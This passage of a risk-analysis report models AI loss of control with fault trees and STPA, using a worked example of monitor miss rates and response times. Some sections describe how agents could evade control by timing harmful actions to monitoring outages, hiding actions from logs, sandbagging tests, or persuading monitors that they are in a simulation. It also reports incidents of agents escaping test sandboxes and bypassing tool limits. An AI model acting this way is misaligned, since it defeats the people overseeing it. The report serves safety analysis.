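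One obstacle is that loss of control has no equivalent of ATT&CK, as Jackson and colleagues note. This is partly due to a lack of data and agreement, and researchers could narrow the gap by compiling a catalogue from incidents in which AI systems got round restrictions. But such a catalogue would omit routes to loss of control that no system has yet taken. Reactor engineers could supplement the accident record by working through the plant's design. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that AI developers have no such blueprint, because training produces a system's internal structure and nobody designs it part by part. As long as developers build AI this way, nobody can compile a complete list of failures, even in principle.

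The third step of SaferAI's method also has no direct counterpart for loss of control. Ransomware existed before AI, so an analyst can ask how much AI adds. Without AI there can be no AI loss of control, so the baseline is zero and the increase cannot be expressed as a multiple of it. More records would not change this. An analyst can instead estimate the rate directly or compare a new AI system with an older one, but then lacks a baseline from past data to guide the estimate. Murray and colleagues describe the same difficulty with cyberattacks that nobody currently attempts, such as amateurs sabotaging a uranium plant.

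Because no catastrophe has happened yet, nobody can, even in principle, check the estimated total against outcomes before the disaster that the model is supposed to help prevent. Well-documented near misses are also scarce, partly because companies have reasons to keep quiet. To get more of this data, workshop participants suggested legal protection for people who disclose risks and a neutral body to collect reports, like the one NASA runs for aviation safety. Researchers can also test single steps by experiment, as they already do in cybersecurity by measuring how much better novices do at a hacking task with an AI's help.

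An AI system's tendencies are harder to measure than its abilities. In the ransomware model, criminals supply the intention and the AI supplies only skill, so a test of skill is a reasonable indicator. In many loss-of-control scenarios, however, the AI's own behaviour has to start the sequence. A high score on BountyBench shows that a system can exploit a software flaw when asked, but not how often it would do so against instructions. Better tests would narrow this gap, but workshop participants worried that AI systems may recognise when they are being tested.

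If a system deliberately does badly on tests, or the testers fail to bring out its full ability, every estimate based on its scores will be too low. This is a common-cause failure in the evidence, and Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of this failure would matter more than any other number in the model. Running more tests of the same kind would not remove it, because the new scores would have the same fault.

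## Analysing an AI developer's controls without a fault tree

Some safety engineers think a fault tree is the wrong tool for analysing loss of control, even when good probability estimates are available. Disasters can happen when every part of a system works as designed, and a gradual loss of control may have no event that starts it. Carlucci and colleagues gave both reasons for not using fault trees in their June 2026 study of AI coding agents inside a company that develops them. One of the four researchers, Jakub Kryś, had also worked on the 2025 cyberattack models, so the choice was not due to unfamiliarity with numerical methods.

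### Accidents in which no part fails

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software was meant to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected the ground. The legs normally produced a false signal when they unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. The programmers had set the software to start early to even out the processor's workload, so it picked up the false signal and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. The legs and the software both met their specifications.

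In a milder case from the nuclear record, a faulty chip caused the false alarm of 3 June 1980, but a command aircraft took off because that was ordinary procedure for the conference that closed the incident.

Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, argues that fault trees miss such accidents because analysts study the parts separately and then combine the results. This works if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, have no feedback loops, and interact in ways that an analyst can examine one pair at a time. The parts must also fail randomly enough for their failures to have a probability, and Leveson thinks software and people do not. Flawed software fails whenever the conditions that trigger the flaw arise, rather than at a random time as a worn valve might.

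A fault tree could still have represented the Mars crash. An AND gate would join the false leg signal to the early start of the software, and each would have a probability close to 1. But nobody thought of the combination. Probabilities can also express an analyst's uncertainty about whether a program has a flaw, although every copy of the program would share that flaw.

Another of the handbook's examples is a common-cause failure, a kind that fault tree analysts already know about. An aircraft had a system for clearing smoke from a failed battery, but the battery failure also cut the system's power. The case is still a reason not to trust precise estimates, because the manufacturer had estimated that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, and two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

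The objection is therefore stronger as a criticism of how analysts find causes than of what a fault tree can represent.

### STPA step by step

Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. People and machines have to keep a process within safe limits, and accidents happen when their control is inadequate, whether or not anything has broken. Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents.

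The first step is to list the losses that the people responsible for the system would find unacceptable, and then the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a system state that would cause a loss under worst-case conditions. Carlucci and colleagues list six losses, including loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure. They define losses from the company's point of view and do not analyse harm to society separately. One of their eight hazards is that the safeguards do not match the AI's actual abilities. Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, here that the safeguards must always match those abilities.

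In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of the commands that people and systems give each other and the information that comes back. The study's three controllers are the safety and security team, the software engineers and the AI agent. The agent takes commands from the people and acts on the company's code, so it is both a controller and controlled. Every controller relies on a "process model", its picture of what the system it controls is doing. Many accidents happen because that picture is wrong or out of date.

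The third step is to examine each command for four ways in which it could be unsafe. This is how they apply to the safety team's command to stop an AI agent:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The agent keeps running while it produces harmful output |
| Somebody gives it when it is not needed | The agent was working normally |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The agent has already produced the harmful output |
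| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Does not apply to a single stop command |

The fourth step is to work out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. The controller may make a bad decision despite good information, or because the information is wrong or late. A correct command may also fail to arrive, or arrive without having the intended effect.

Carlucci and colleagues examined seven kinds of command and action, and identified 22 ways these could be unsafe and about 250 loss scenarios. They found the scenarios too detailed to use, so they grouped them into what they call approximately 30 general types, although their table lists 35. Many of these types involve no broken part. For example, each controller may assume that another is dealing with the problem, or staff may have seen so many harmless warnings that they stop reacting to real ones.

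### Missing owners, late commands and slow erosion

Carlucci and colleagues also used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), in which the analyst reads a description of how a system is supposed to run and looks for gaps. AI companies do not publish such a description, so the team compiled one from safety frameworks, model documentation and legislation. For four of the controls in it, the public record names nobody who carries them out:

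- maintaining the policy on what the AI may access;
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of AI;
- pausing or restricting a model that people no longer trust;
- reporting incidents to the regulator.

California law already requires the risk assessments and the incident reports. Companies may have filled all four roles without saying so, so the team presents these as gaps in disclosure.

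The study also reports that a named official can expand the use of a model before a full audit, but that nobody has matching authority to reduce it. This seems slightly overstated, because the team's table gives the executive safety officer power to restrict deployment when making scaling decisions. The gap may be only that nobody is named as responsible for pulling back a model already in use.

The STPA results show how delay can make a sound control fail. Staff may correctly decide to stop an AI agent but need approval first, or the warning may reach them late. The problem has the same form as the comparison of decision time with resolution time in the launch models. Suppose that staff take 20 minutes on average to stop a harmful action, and that their response times follow the exponential distribution those models use. If the action takes an hour to do harm, staff are too late e^(−60/20),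 or 5 percent, of the time. If a faster AI does the same harm in 20 minutes, staff with the same response times are too late 37 percent of the time.

For gradual change, the team used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). The analyst describes the system as connected activities and considers what happens when several of them vary within their normal range at once. The main finding is that, over months, people make exceptions to the policies that govern the engineers, the AI agent, the code reviewers and the monitoring, and take on more reviewing than they have time for. Each adjustment is reasonable by itself, but they all respond to the same pressures and reduce the margin of safety.

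Suppose three independent checks each miss 10 percent of harmful changes, so that one harmful change in 1,000 gets past all three. If each check gets worse and misses 20 percent, eight in 1,000 get through, although no check has failed and nobody could identify when the system became unsafe.

The FRAM analysis also found that the problem can arise suddenly, when a company upgrades its AI model but keeps safeguards adjusted for the old one. It can arise more slowly as code and tests written by the AI become the standard by which people judge its later work.

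These findings are still hypotheses, and Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed that any of these patterns occurs in practice. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but the team had only published accounts of how people are supposed to work. The method also assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it does not cover an AI that deliberately works against its controls.

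### A general catalogue of causes

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, a December 2025 paper that shares an author with the June 2026 study, covers AI systems more generally. (STAMP is the theory of accidents behind STPA.) It describes a single control loop, in which people supervise a system that contains an AI, and lists what could go wrong in each part of that loop.

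The people in charge may have no adequate safety rules, or may relax good ones after a lucky period without accidents. They may know they should switch the system off but depend on it too much to do so. Their process model may be wrong because they misjudge the AI's abilities or goals, and overestimating its abilities can be as dangerous as underestimating them. The AI may disregard a command because it has goals of its own, but in one scenario it disobeys because it correctly sees that obeying would create a hazard. A fault tree with an event called "AI disobeys" would count this as a failure.

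The paper's account of gradual decline also helps answer the objection that there may be no starting event. Drawing on Leveson's earlier work, it describes control systems that weaken as organisations grow complacent, until some event exposes several weaknesses at once. An analyst could therefore use an AND gate to combine the weakened safeguards with a triggering event. A fault tree's top event can also be a lasting state, so people might already have lost control, in the sense used here, before the trigger occurred. The objection applies more strongly to event trees, which do need an initiating event.

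The catalogue leaves out management and regulation above the people in the loop, which is where the STECA analysis found most of its gaps. It also leaves out interactions among several AIs and sabotage by people. The paper does not claim that the catalogue is complete or better than the alternatives, and it leaves open whether the catalogue could apply to superintelligent AI.

### The same argument about nuclear command

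Leveson's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019) had already made this case about the systems that control nuclear weapons. She attributes their safety record mostly to conservative engineering, including simple mechanical safeguards against accidental detonation and little use of software in critical functions. She expects future systems to contain far more software, and thinks methods that look only for failed components will not be able to show that those systems are safe.

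Her main example is a 2005 STPA study of the American missile defence system, done soon after she invented the method. The hazard was the inadvertent launch of an interceptor, which destroys missiles by colliding with them. The published scenarios use a fictional version of the system. In one, a command meant for a test could reach a live launch station in the short time before the control computer registered that real interceptors were connected. The November 1979 alarm was the reverse, with test data reaching a live warning display. In another scenario, the computer enables a launch and then cancels it, but the two messages travel on separate channels and arrive in the wrong order.

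STPA also suits the analysis of human decisions. In STPA, a mistaken nuclear launch is an unsafe command from leaders whose process model wrongly includes an attack. The analyst would then ask what information should have corrected that model. In 1979 and 1980, officers corrected a false picture of an attack by comparing the displays with raw sensor data.

Leveson, who invented STPA, wanted to keep AI out of nuclear command. She called it an "unassurable" technology and did not expect new methods of analysis to make it trustworthy enough for the most critical uses in the foreseeable future. Researchers nevertheless apply STPA to AI companies. Her criticism of the older tools has become slightly milder. In 2019 she called their assumption that accidents come from component failures "obsolete". *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes the assumptions behind fault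 trees and standard probabilistic risk assessment as "no longer complete".

### Long lists without a ranking

Defenders of fault trees can reply that the trees aren't limited to hardware failures. The 2013 launch tree includes decisions by officers and leaders, and the 2017 tree for AI catastrophe includes the possibility that nobody tries to make an AI safe. A tree could also include the event "Nobody has the authority to pause the model".

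STPA also doesn't produce the probabilities that decision makers need. Because it defines hazards by worst-case conditions, a remote possibility can stay on the list beside a likely one. A company with time to fix only five of the 35 types of scenario could not tell from the analysis which five to choose. Carlucci and colleagues left their findings unranked because estimates based on public documents would look better grounded than they were. They expect companies to rank the findings using their own records.

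In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, Leveson gives a more general reason for avoiding probabilities. She says that likelihood is "impossible to predict with any accuracy", because new systems differ from old ones and people change how they use them. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, similarly argues that expert judgement without numbers may suit AI best, since data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. Scarce data are a good reason to distrust a precise estimate, but a company still has to decide what to fix first. If it does not estimate likelihoods openly, its staff will probably do so in their heads. Zio (2016), in *Uncertainty treatment in risk analysis of complex systems*, argues that STAMP and FRAM can reduce surprises, but that decisions about risk also need other methods.

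The results also depend on who does the analysis. Hulme and Stanton, in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, report a test in which 30 experts used three methods for investigating accidents, one of them the sister method of STPA. Agreement between experts was weak to moderate, but significantly higher for the sister method than for the other two. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would probably have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. They also used a language model to generate the loss scenarios and another instance of it to group them, which may have affected which scenarios they considered. The experiment with the car that would not start showed a similar weakness in fault trees.

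Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. They are promoting their own method, and they mainly cite presentations at MIT workshops as evidence. A longer list of scenarios also helps only if people can tell which ones matter.

### Adding unsafe commands to a fault tree

Nuclear engineers have combined STPA with fault trees. *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* (Williams and Clark, 2019) describes a procedure developed at Sandia National Laboratories for reactors with digital controls. The analyst uses the first three steps of STPA to find unsafe commands, then adds them to an ordinary fault tree as "undeveloped events", whose causes still need to be analysed. The usual Boolean algebra gives the minimal cut sets.

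They tried this on an imaginary system that supplies water to two steam generators and fails only if both are lost. The ordinary fault tree had 36 cut sets and the combined one had 256:

| What the cut set contains | Number |
|---|---|
| Hardware failures only | 36 |
| Hardware failures and unsafe commands | 120 |
| Unsafe commands only | 100 |

The ordinary tree had therefore missed every combination that involved the digital controls. The larger tree also showed that eight of the 18 digital components needed less attention, because they appeared in no cut set. But the number of cut sets is a poor measure of risk. Williams and Clark did not assign probabilities to the 220 new ones, which could account for most of the danger or almost none of it.

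Later work on reactors has gone further. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2020) calls fault tree analysis the "workhorse" of the nuclear industry and adds STPA to it. *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (2021) bases a full risk assessment on a combined tree of hardware and software failures.

An AI company could do the same. It would use STPA to identify events such as a stop command that comes too late, and a fault tree to show what else has to go wrong before that leads to serious harm. In the tree, the analyst would treat the policies found with FRAM to affect every safeguard as a common cause, and so would not multiply the safeguards' failure probabilities as if they were independent.

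A fault tree cannot contain feedback loops. If AI-written tests gradually weaken the review of later AI-written code, the analyst has to estimate the review's failure probability for a particular date and revise that estimate as the code changes. Companies would therefore need to update the tree regularly, particularly after each new model.

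## A worked fault tree for AI loss of control

The small fault tree in this section shows how missed warnings and late stop commands combine. It concerns an AI agent that a company developed and uses internally to write code, run experiments and manage its computers. All the rates and probabilities, including the variations below, are illustrative.

### An event that an observer could recognise

A company could lose control of its agent and not notice for months, so the tree's top event must be one that somebody could date. Here, the top event is that the agent takes a serious unauthorised action, people do not stop it in time, and it causes serious, irreversible harm.

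An investigator could establish this from what the agent was allowed to do, what it did, when anyone stopped it, and what damage remained. The agent's motives do not matter. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) similarly treats an action as out of scope if it is aimed at something outside the agent's permitted range, whatever the intention behind it. The company would also have to set the threshold for serious harm in advance.

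The top event is the point at which loss of control becomes visible, which may be long after it began.

### The base case

Suppose the company's agents take 20 serious unauthorised actions a year. An automatic monitor misses 10% of them, a separate review misses 20%, and either check can raise the alarm. Staff then stop the agent an average of 30 minutes after the action, and their response times follow an exponential distribution. The intervention window, which is the time before the harm may become permanent, is two hours. Of the actions that nobody stops within the window, one in 1,000 does serious, irreversible harm.

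At the top of the tree, an AND gate joins an uncontained action to the harm becoming irreversible. An action can be uncontained in two ways, joined by an OR gate: both checks miss it, or a check detects it but staff stop it too late. The yearly rate of the top event is

x = N · [m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁m₂) · e^(−w/y)] · H,

where N is the number of actions, m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates, w is the window, y is the mean response time and H is the probability of irreversible harm.

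The checks miss 20 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.4 actions a year. Staff stop a fraction e^(−120/30) = e^(−4) = 0.018 of the other 19.6 too late, which adds 0.36 a year. The total is 0.76 uncontained actions a year. Multiplying by 0.001 gives about 0.0008 irreversible harms a year, or about one every 1,300 years.

The response time is plausible. Carlucci and colleagues cite a 30-minute review delay that OpenAI has reported for its monitoring of internal coding agents. Stopping the agent would take longer, because this delay covers only the time before review.

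### The nuclear tree with the error reversed

The steps correspond fairly closely to those in the nuclear models:

| Inadvertent launch | AI loss of control |
|---|---|
| An alarm suggests an attack | The agent takes a harmful action |
| A second sensor corroborates the alarm | A check detects the action |
| Decision time | Intervention window |
| Resolution time | Response time |
| Launch | Irreversible harm |
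| **The error: leaders act on a false alarm** | **The error: people do not act in time on a real one** |

Both trees use the formula e^(−w/y) for the chance that people run out of time. Nuclear officers need the time to establish that no attack is under way, while the AI company's staff need it to establish that a problem is real and stop it.

Because of this reversal, requiring two sensors to agree makes a mistaken launch less likely, but a similar rule would make AI loss of control more likely. If the AI company required both checks to agree before anyone stopped an agent, it would miss 28 percent of harmful actions (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or 5.6 a year, and the total risk would be nearly eight times higher.

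The consequences of doing nothing are reversed too. If leaders do not decide in time, they launch no missiles, whereas an AI agent carries on unless somebody intervenes. The company could change this by making the agent pause at every alarm until a person clears it, which would remove most of the late stops. An unnecessary pause loses some work, while an unnecessary launch could kill millions of people, so the company can tolerate far more false alarms than a nuclear command can.

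Even so, false alarms affect how people treat real ones. If the checks raise ten false alarms a day, only about one alarm in 190 is genuine. Staff who dismissed every alarm would be right more than 99 percent of the time.

The base case leaves out this danger, although something like it has happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking ability and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. They were wrong to dismiss the alert, which was genuine, unlike the false alarm that Petrov dismissed in 1983.

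The rest of the timeline shows how far a response can lag behind events. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) dates the start of the main attack to 8 July and its peak to 11–13 July. Another internal alert came on 19 July, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents the next day. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

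An exponential distribution with a mean of 30 minutes cannot account for such delays. Under that distribution, the probability that a response takes more than a day is e^(−48), effectively zero. The tree therefore needs a separate branch for genuine alarms that staff dismiss. If staff dismiss 5 percent of genuine alarms, this branch adds 0.98 uncontained actions a year, more than the other two branches combined.

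### What moves the answer

The base case also treats the two checks as independent. If the review instead misses 0.8 of the actions that the monitor has missed, perhaps because both look for the same signs, the two checks together miss 20 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.6 actions a year, four times as many as in the base case. The total rises only about 2.6 times because the late branch hardly changes.

To detect the problem, the company would have to test both checks on the same actions and count how many got past both. Testing each check separately would not reveal it, because the review could still miss 20 percent of all harmful actions, as in the base case, if it missed only 13 percent of those that the monitor caught.

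The intervention window matters even more than this, because it is in the exponent. Halving it to one hour quadruples the total. Using an average window can also understate the total. If half the actions allow 3 hours 55 minutes and the other half allow five minutes, the average is still two hours, but the total is more than eleven times higher. Nearly all the late stops then come from the fast actions, just as most unresolved alarms in the 2013 launch model came from apparent submarine attacks.

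| Version of the tree | Missed per year | Stopped too late per year | Irreversible harms per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.00076 |
| Review misses 0.8 of what the monitor misses | 1.60 | 0.34 | 0.0019 |
| Window of one hour | 0.40 | 2.65 | 0.0031 |
| Half the windows last only five minutes | 0.40 | 8.30 | 0.0087 |
| Last factor 0.000001 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.00000076 |
| Last factor 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.076 |

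The last factor, the probability that an uncontained action does irreversible harm, has a much larger effect than any of these. Varying it from 0.000001 to 0.1 moves the total from one such harm every 1.3 million years to one every 13 years. Two people could therefore agree about everything the company can readily observe and still disagree about whether the risk is negligible or intolerable. Experience would resolve their disagreement slowly, because there would be less than one uncontained action a year to learn from.

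The company can reduce this factor without knowing its value. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) divides expected harm into reversible and irreversible parts. It argues that neither review nor the ability to undo damage can substitute for preventing irreversible harm by removing the agent's ability to cause it. In this tree, review helps while the window is open. But if an action does permanent harm at once, the window is zero and only prevention can help. If all routes to irreversible harm were equally likely, removing the agent's access to nine tenths of them would reduce the total tenfold, whatever its starting value.

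### Where the twenty actions come from

The 20 actions a year could have a tree of their own. Bouke splits the chance of an out-of-scope effect, e, into the probability a that the agent attempts one and the probability b that its environment lets the attempt succeed:

e = ab.

If agents made 200 attempts a year and the company's access controls blocked nine out of ten, 20 would succeed. Halving either the number of attempts or the share that succeed would halve that number. Bouke warns, however, that the two are not separate properties of the agent and its environment, because what an agent tries next depends partly on what has already been blocked. If tighter controls halved the share that succeed but agents responded by making 50% more attempts, 15 would succeed rather than 10.

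Agents can also give up. In Bouke's model, each attempt at a task may end in authorised completion, a safe stop or an escape from the permitted range, or the agent may try again. If these three endings have constant probabilities s, g and e, and h is their sum, the chance of an escape within K attempts is

F = (e/h) · [1 − (1 − h)^K].

A task that the agent cannot complete within its permissions has s = 0. If e and g are both 1 percent, half of all runs end in an escape. Raising g to 4 percent cuts this to 20 percent, and limiting the agent to ten attempts cuts it to 9 percent with g still at 1 percent. If the agent never gives up and nobody stops it, it will eventually escape. Letting the agent report that a task is impossible and limiting how often it may retry are therefore simple safeguards that act before either check is needed.

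Running more agents raises the risk by an amount that depends on how alike they are. If ten agents each have a 1 percent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is 9.6 percent if they are independent, and may be from 1 to 10 percent if they are not. Bouke stresses that analysts must show that agents are independent, since agents that never communicate may still share a model or an environment. Strong dependence makes it less likely that at least one escapes, but more likely that many escape together.

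### A published chain of five events

Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, built a similar model after the Hugging Face intrusion. Their incident requires five events. The agent takes a forbidden shortcut to a better score, gets out of its test environment, gains usable access to something outside, keeps it long enough to act, and goes undetected. They simulated 100,000 runs under each of four sets of controls:

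| Controls | Runs ending in an incident |
|---|---|
| Weak throughout | 2.5% |
| Strong network isolation only | 1.9% |
| Strong monitoring only | 1.1% |
| Strong throughout | 0.3% |

All the inputs are assumptions, and Ozer and colleagues say the percentages have no meaning outside the model. They trust the comparisons more. They ran the model 300 times, varying every coefficient by up to 25 percent, and strong controls throughout always gave the lowest rate and weak controls throughout the highest.

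That result was almost inevitable, because a stronger control can only reduce the risk in this model and the best set was stronger than the others in every respect. The size of the reduction, which ranged from 74 to 98 percent, is more informative, although the test did not vary the assumed strength of each control. Isolation versus monitoring is a fairer comparison, because neither is stronger in every respect.

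This model improves on the worked tree in one respect, by linking four of the five stages through a common cause, the agent's capability. A more capable agent is more likely to succeed at each of the four. Of the runs with the most capable agents and the weakest monitoring, 6.2 percent ended in an incident, compared with 2.5 percent of all runs with weak controls.

### Gradual dependence with no starting event

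A company could also lose control without any unauthorised action. Suppose staff hand the agent more and more of their work, with approval each time, until nobody else can run the company's systems. They could still switch the agent off, but doing so would halt the company, so they would hesitate even when they should act. The worked tree gives this route a probability of zero because none of the 20 actions occurs in it.

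*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps a sudden and a gradual loss of control step by step, without probabilities. A fault tree could represent the sudden version, in which a superintelligent AI carries out a plan that kills everyone. In the gradual version, useful AI systems spread through the economy and displace workers, until people cannot afford basic necessities and lose their autonomy. Chin attributes the gradual loss to many interacting systems, with no single agent or defining event, and thinks it would be hard to prevent at the source because people want the useful AI that starts it.

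Chin's historical analogy is easier to put in a tree. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded in less than half an hour. Automated trading had spread over years before a large sell order set off the crash. An analyst could represent such a case by recalculating the tree as conditions change. If the AI company's mean response time grew by a quarter each year as staff lost practice, the total would be nearly four times the base case after three years and more than seven times after five, even though no part had failed in any year.

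A tree for a single year would also undervalue the policies that limit dependence. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) reports this pattern in a model of AI failures in a warehouse and a bank, where the effects of governance became noticeable only over longer periods. Over short periods, the warehouse results depended most on detection and response, and the bank results depended most on detection.

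Recalculation does not help if dependence is itself the loss of control. The company would do better to measure dependence directly, for instance by occasionally switching the agent off for a day and recording which tasks nobody else could do.

### A system that chooses its moment

The tree uses average miss rates, which is reasonable if harmful actions happen at random times. Suppose both checks are out of service 1 percent of the time, when they miss everything, and miss about 1 percent of actions the rest of the time. The average is 2 percent, as in the base case. But an agent that could tell when the checks were down and waited for an outage would get past them every time. All 20 actions would then be uncontained, 26 times as many as in the base case. Halving the length of the outages would not help, because the agent could still wait for one.

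Barrett and colleagues faced the same problem with terrorists who might wait for a nuclear crisis before attacking. Ozer and colleagues acknowledge it for AI. They point out that an agent escapes containment by trying to, unlike a component that fails at random. They add that adversarial risk analysis, which models what an opponent wants and can do, suits such cases. Their model nevertheless uses fixed probabilities, as the worked tree does.

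A system that chose its moment would probably not act 20 times a year either. It might behave well for years and then act once. The analyst would need the probability that the company's AI is such a system, and the probability that such a system would succeed in doing irreversible harm in a given year. If these are 0.001 and 0.1, the branch adds 0.0001 a year, about an eighth of the base case. If they are 0.01 and 0.5, it adds 0.005 a year, more than six times the base case. Past good behaviour would be weak evidence of which pair is closer to the truth, because a system waiting for its moment would have behaved as well as a safe one.

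Concealment also distorts the other inputs. Bouke notes that it keeps attempts and escapes out of the logs, so estimates based on the logs are too low. If the agent hid one extra action a year from both checks, uncontained actions would rise from 0.76 to 1.76 a year, but the company's records would look the same.

### What the tree is good for even so

The tree can still help the company decide what to improve. Both branches share the last factor, so it cancels when the company compares two improvements, if missed actions and late stops are equally likely to do irreversible harm. Missed actions may well be more likely to do so, because they can continue for longer.

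Other unknowns do not cancel. This table gives the number of uncontained actions per year after three possible improvements, first with independent checks and then with a review that misses 0.8 of what the monitor misses:

| Improvement | Independent checks | Dependent checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 1.94 |
| Halve the response time | 0.41 (46% lower) | 1.61 (17% lower) |
| Halve the monitor's miss rate | 0.56 (26% lower) | 1.15 (41% lower) |
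| Halve the number of unauthorised actions | 0.38 (50% lower) | 0.97 (50% lower) |

Halving the number of unauthorised actions is best in both cases. Responding faster comes second if the checks are independent, and improving the monitor comes second if they tend to miss the same actions. A company with money for only one of those two should therefore first find out how often its checks fail together.

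## Where the branch probabilities would come from

The rates and probabilities in the worked tree are illustrative, so a company that wanted to use it would have to replace them. Earlier models got their inputs in four ways:

| Model | Counted from records | Measured in tests | Judged by people | Filled by a prior or an assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | Component failures, operator and maintenance errors | – | Steps nobody had experience with | How often similar parts fail together |
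| Hellman's Cuban chain, 2008 | Initiating events, crises | – | First nuclear use, escalation | – |
| Launch tree, 2013 | False alarms, crises | – | Decision and resolution times, nuclear terrorism | Promotion of an alarm, launch, three terrorism factors |
| Baum and colleagues' AI model, 2017 | – | – | Three conditions | Three conditions set to 1 |
| Carlsmith's premises, 2021 | – | – | All six | – |
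| Ransomware model, 2025 | Criminal groups, types of attack, ransoms | The AI's hacking ability | The AI's effect on each input | Unlisted causes set to 0 |
| Ozer and colleagues' chain, 2026 | – | – | – | All five stages |

In both models of nuclear war, the records cover alarms and crises but not the decision to use a weapon. The models of AI catastrophe have no counted or measured inputs. A company should be able to collect better data on its own AI agents, because they run many thousands of times and can leave a transcript of each session.

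### Incidents and their denominators

Incident records could supply the rate of unauthorised actions, which was 20 a year in the worked tree. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incident. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a token or fee requirement to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases identified so far had minimal impact.

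Each of these cases could be an event in a fault tree, but to estimate a rate, an analyst also needs the number of sessions in which the same thing could have happened. The analyst would also need to revise the rate whenever the company changed its controls. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations after these cases, so their past rate is weak evidence of the rate under the new arrangement.

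A month earlier, Anthropic had published much fuller counts for a more serious set of four incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, which involved six runs. It found the fourth, a single run, among transcripts that this search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

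Six runs in 141,000 is one in 23,500, while seven in 481 million is one in 69 million. The second rate is about 2,900 times lower, mainly because the larger search included so many sessions with no sign of internet access. The right denominator for the tree is not either total but the number of runs in which a model had a hacking task, an open connection and no way to finish the task within the exercise. The seven runs are also not independent, because in four of them the same model attacked the same target in the same exercise.

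Comparing two searches can give a rough idea of how many cases both missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. If one search finds a cases, another finds b, and c cases are in both, the estimated total is ab/c. Here that is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, the number already found, so the estimate gives no sign of a fifth incident. But the formula assumes that a case missed by one search is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second, which is doubtful when AI models do the reading. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and the monitors missed the worst of the three incidents Anthropic had studied in depth because they accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

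Public collections have larger gaps. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. This difference probably has more to do with how much each company discloses than with how its models behave. Another 18 are the most interesting of more than 100 cheating solutions that METR found in its own evaluations, and companies shared the last two anonymously.

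METR grades each case by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. A fault tree can use these grades because they show how many layers of defence the agent could have got past. None of the 44 agents took effective steps to disable monitors or erase logs. But an agent that erased its traces would be less likely to appear in the collection, and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

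Collections based on news stories are even less useful. The OECD's monitor labels a story an "incident" if harm has occurred and a "hazard" if harm could plausibly follow. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Source Code Leak Reveals Ambitious AI Agent Capabilities* (2026) labels the leak a hazard, partly because the planned features it revealed might lead to a loss of user control. No agent did anything wrong in that story, so it cannot help estimate the probability of any step in the tree.

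### What developers have to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls also counts, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues give the law's threshold for catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

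Companies that sign the EU code of practice agree to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach (including a model copying its own weights out of the company) and up to 15 for other serious harm. The reports should also include any data on near misses connected with the incident.

Both sets of rules apply mainly when something has already gone badly wrong. A fault tree also needs counts of the much more common failures that safeguards stopped, and of sessions without a failure. Neither set of rules requires developers to report those counts routinely.

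### What a near-miss record needs

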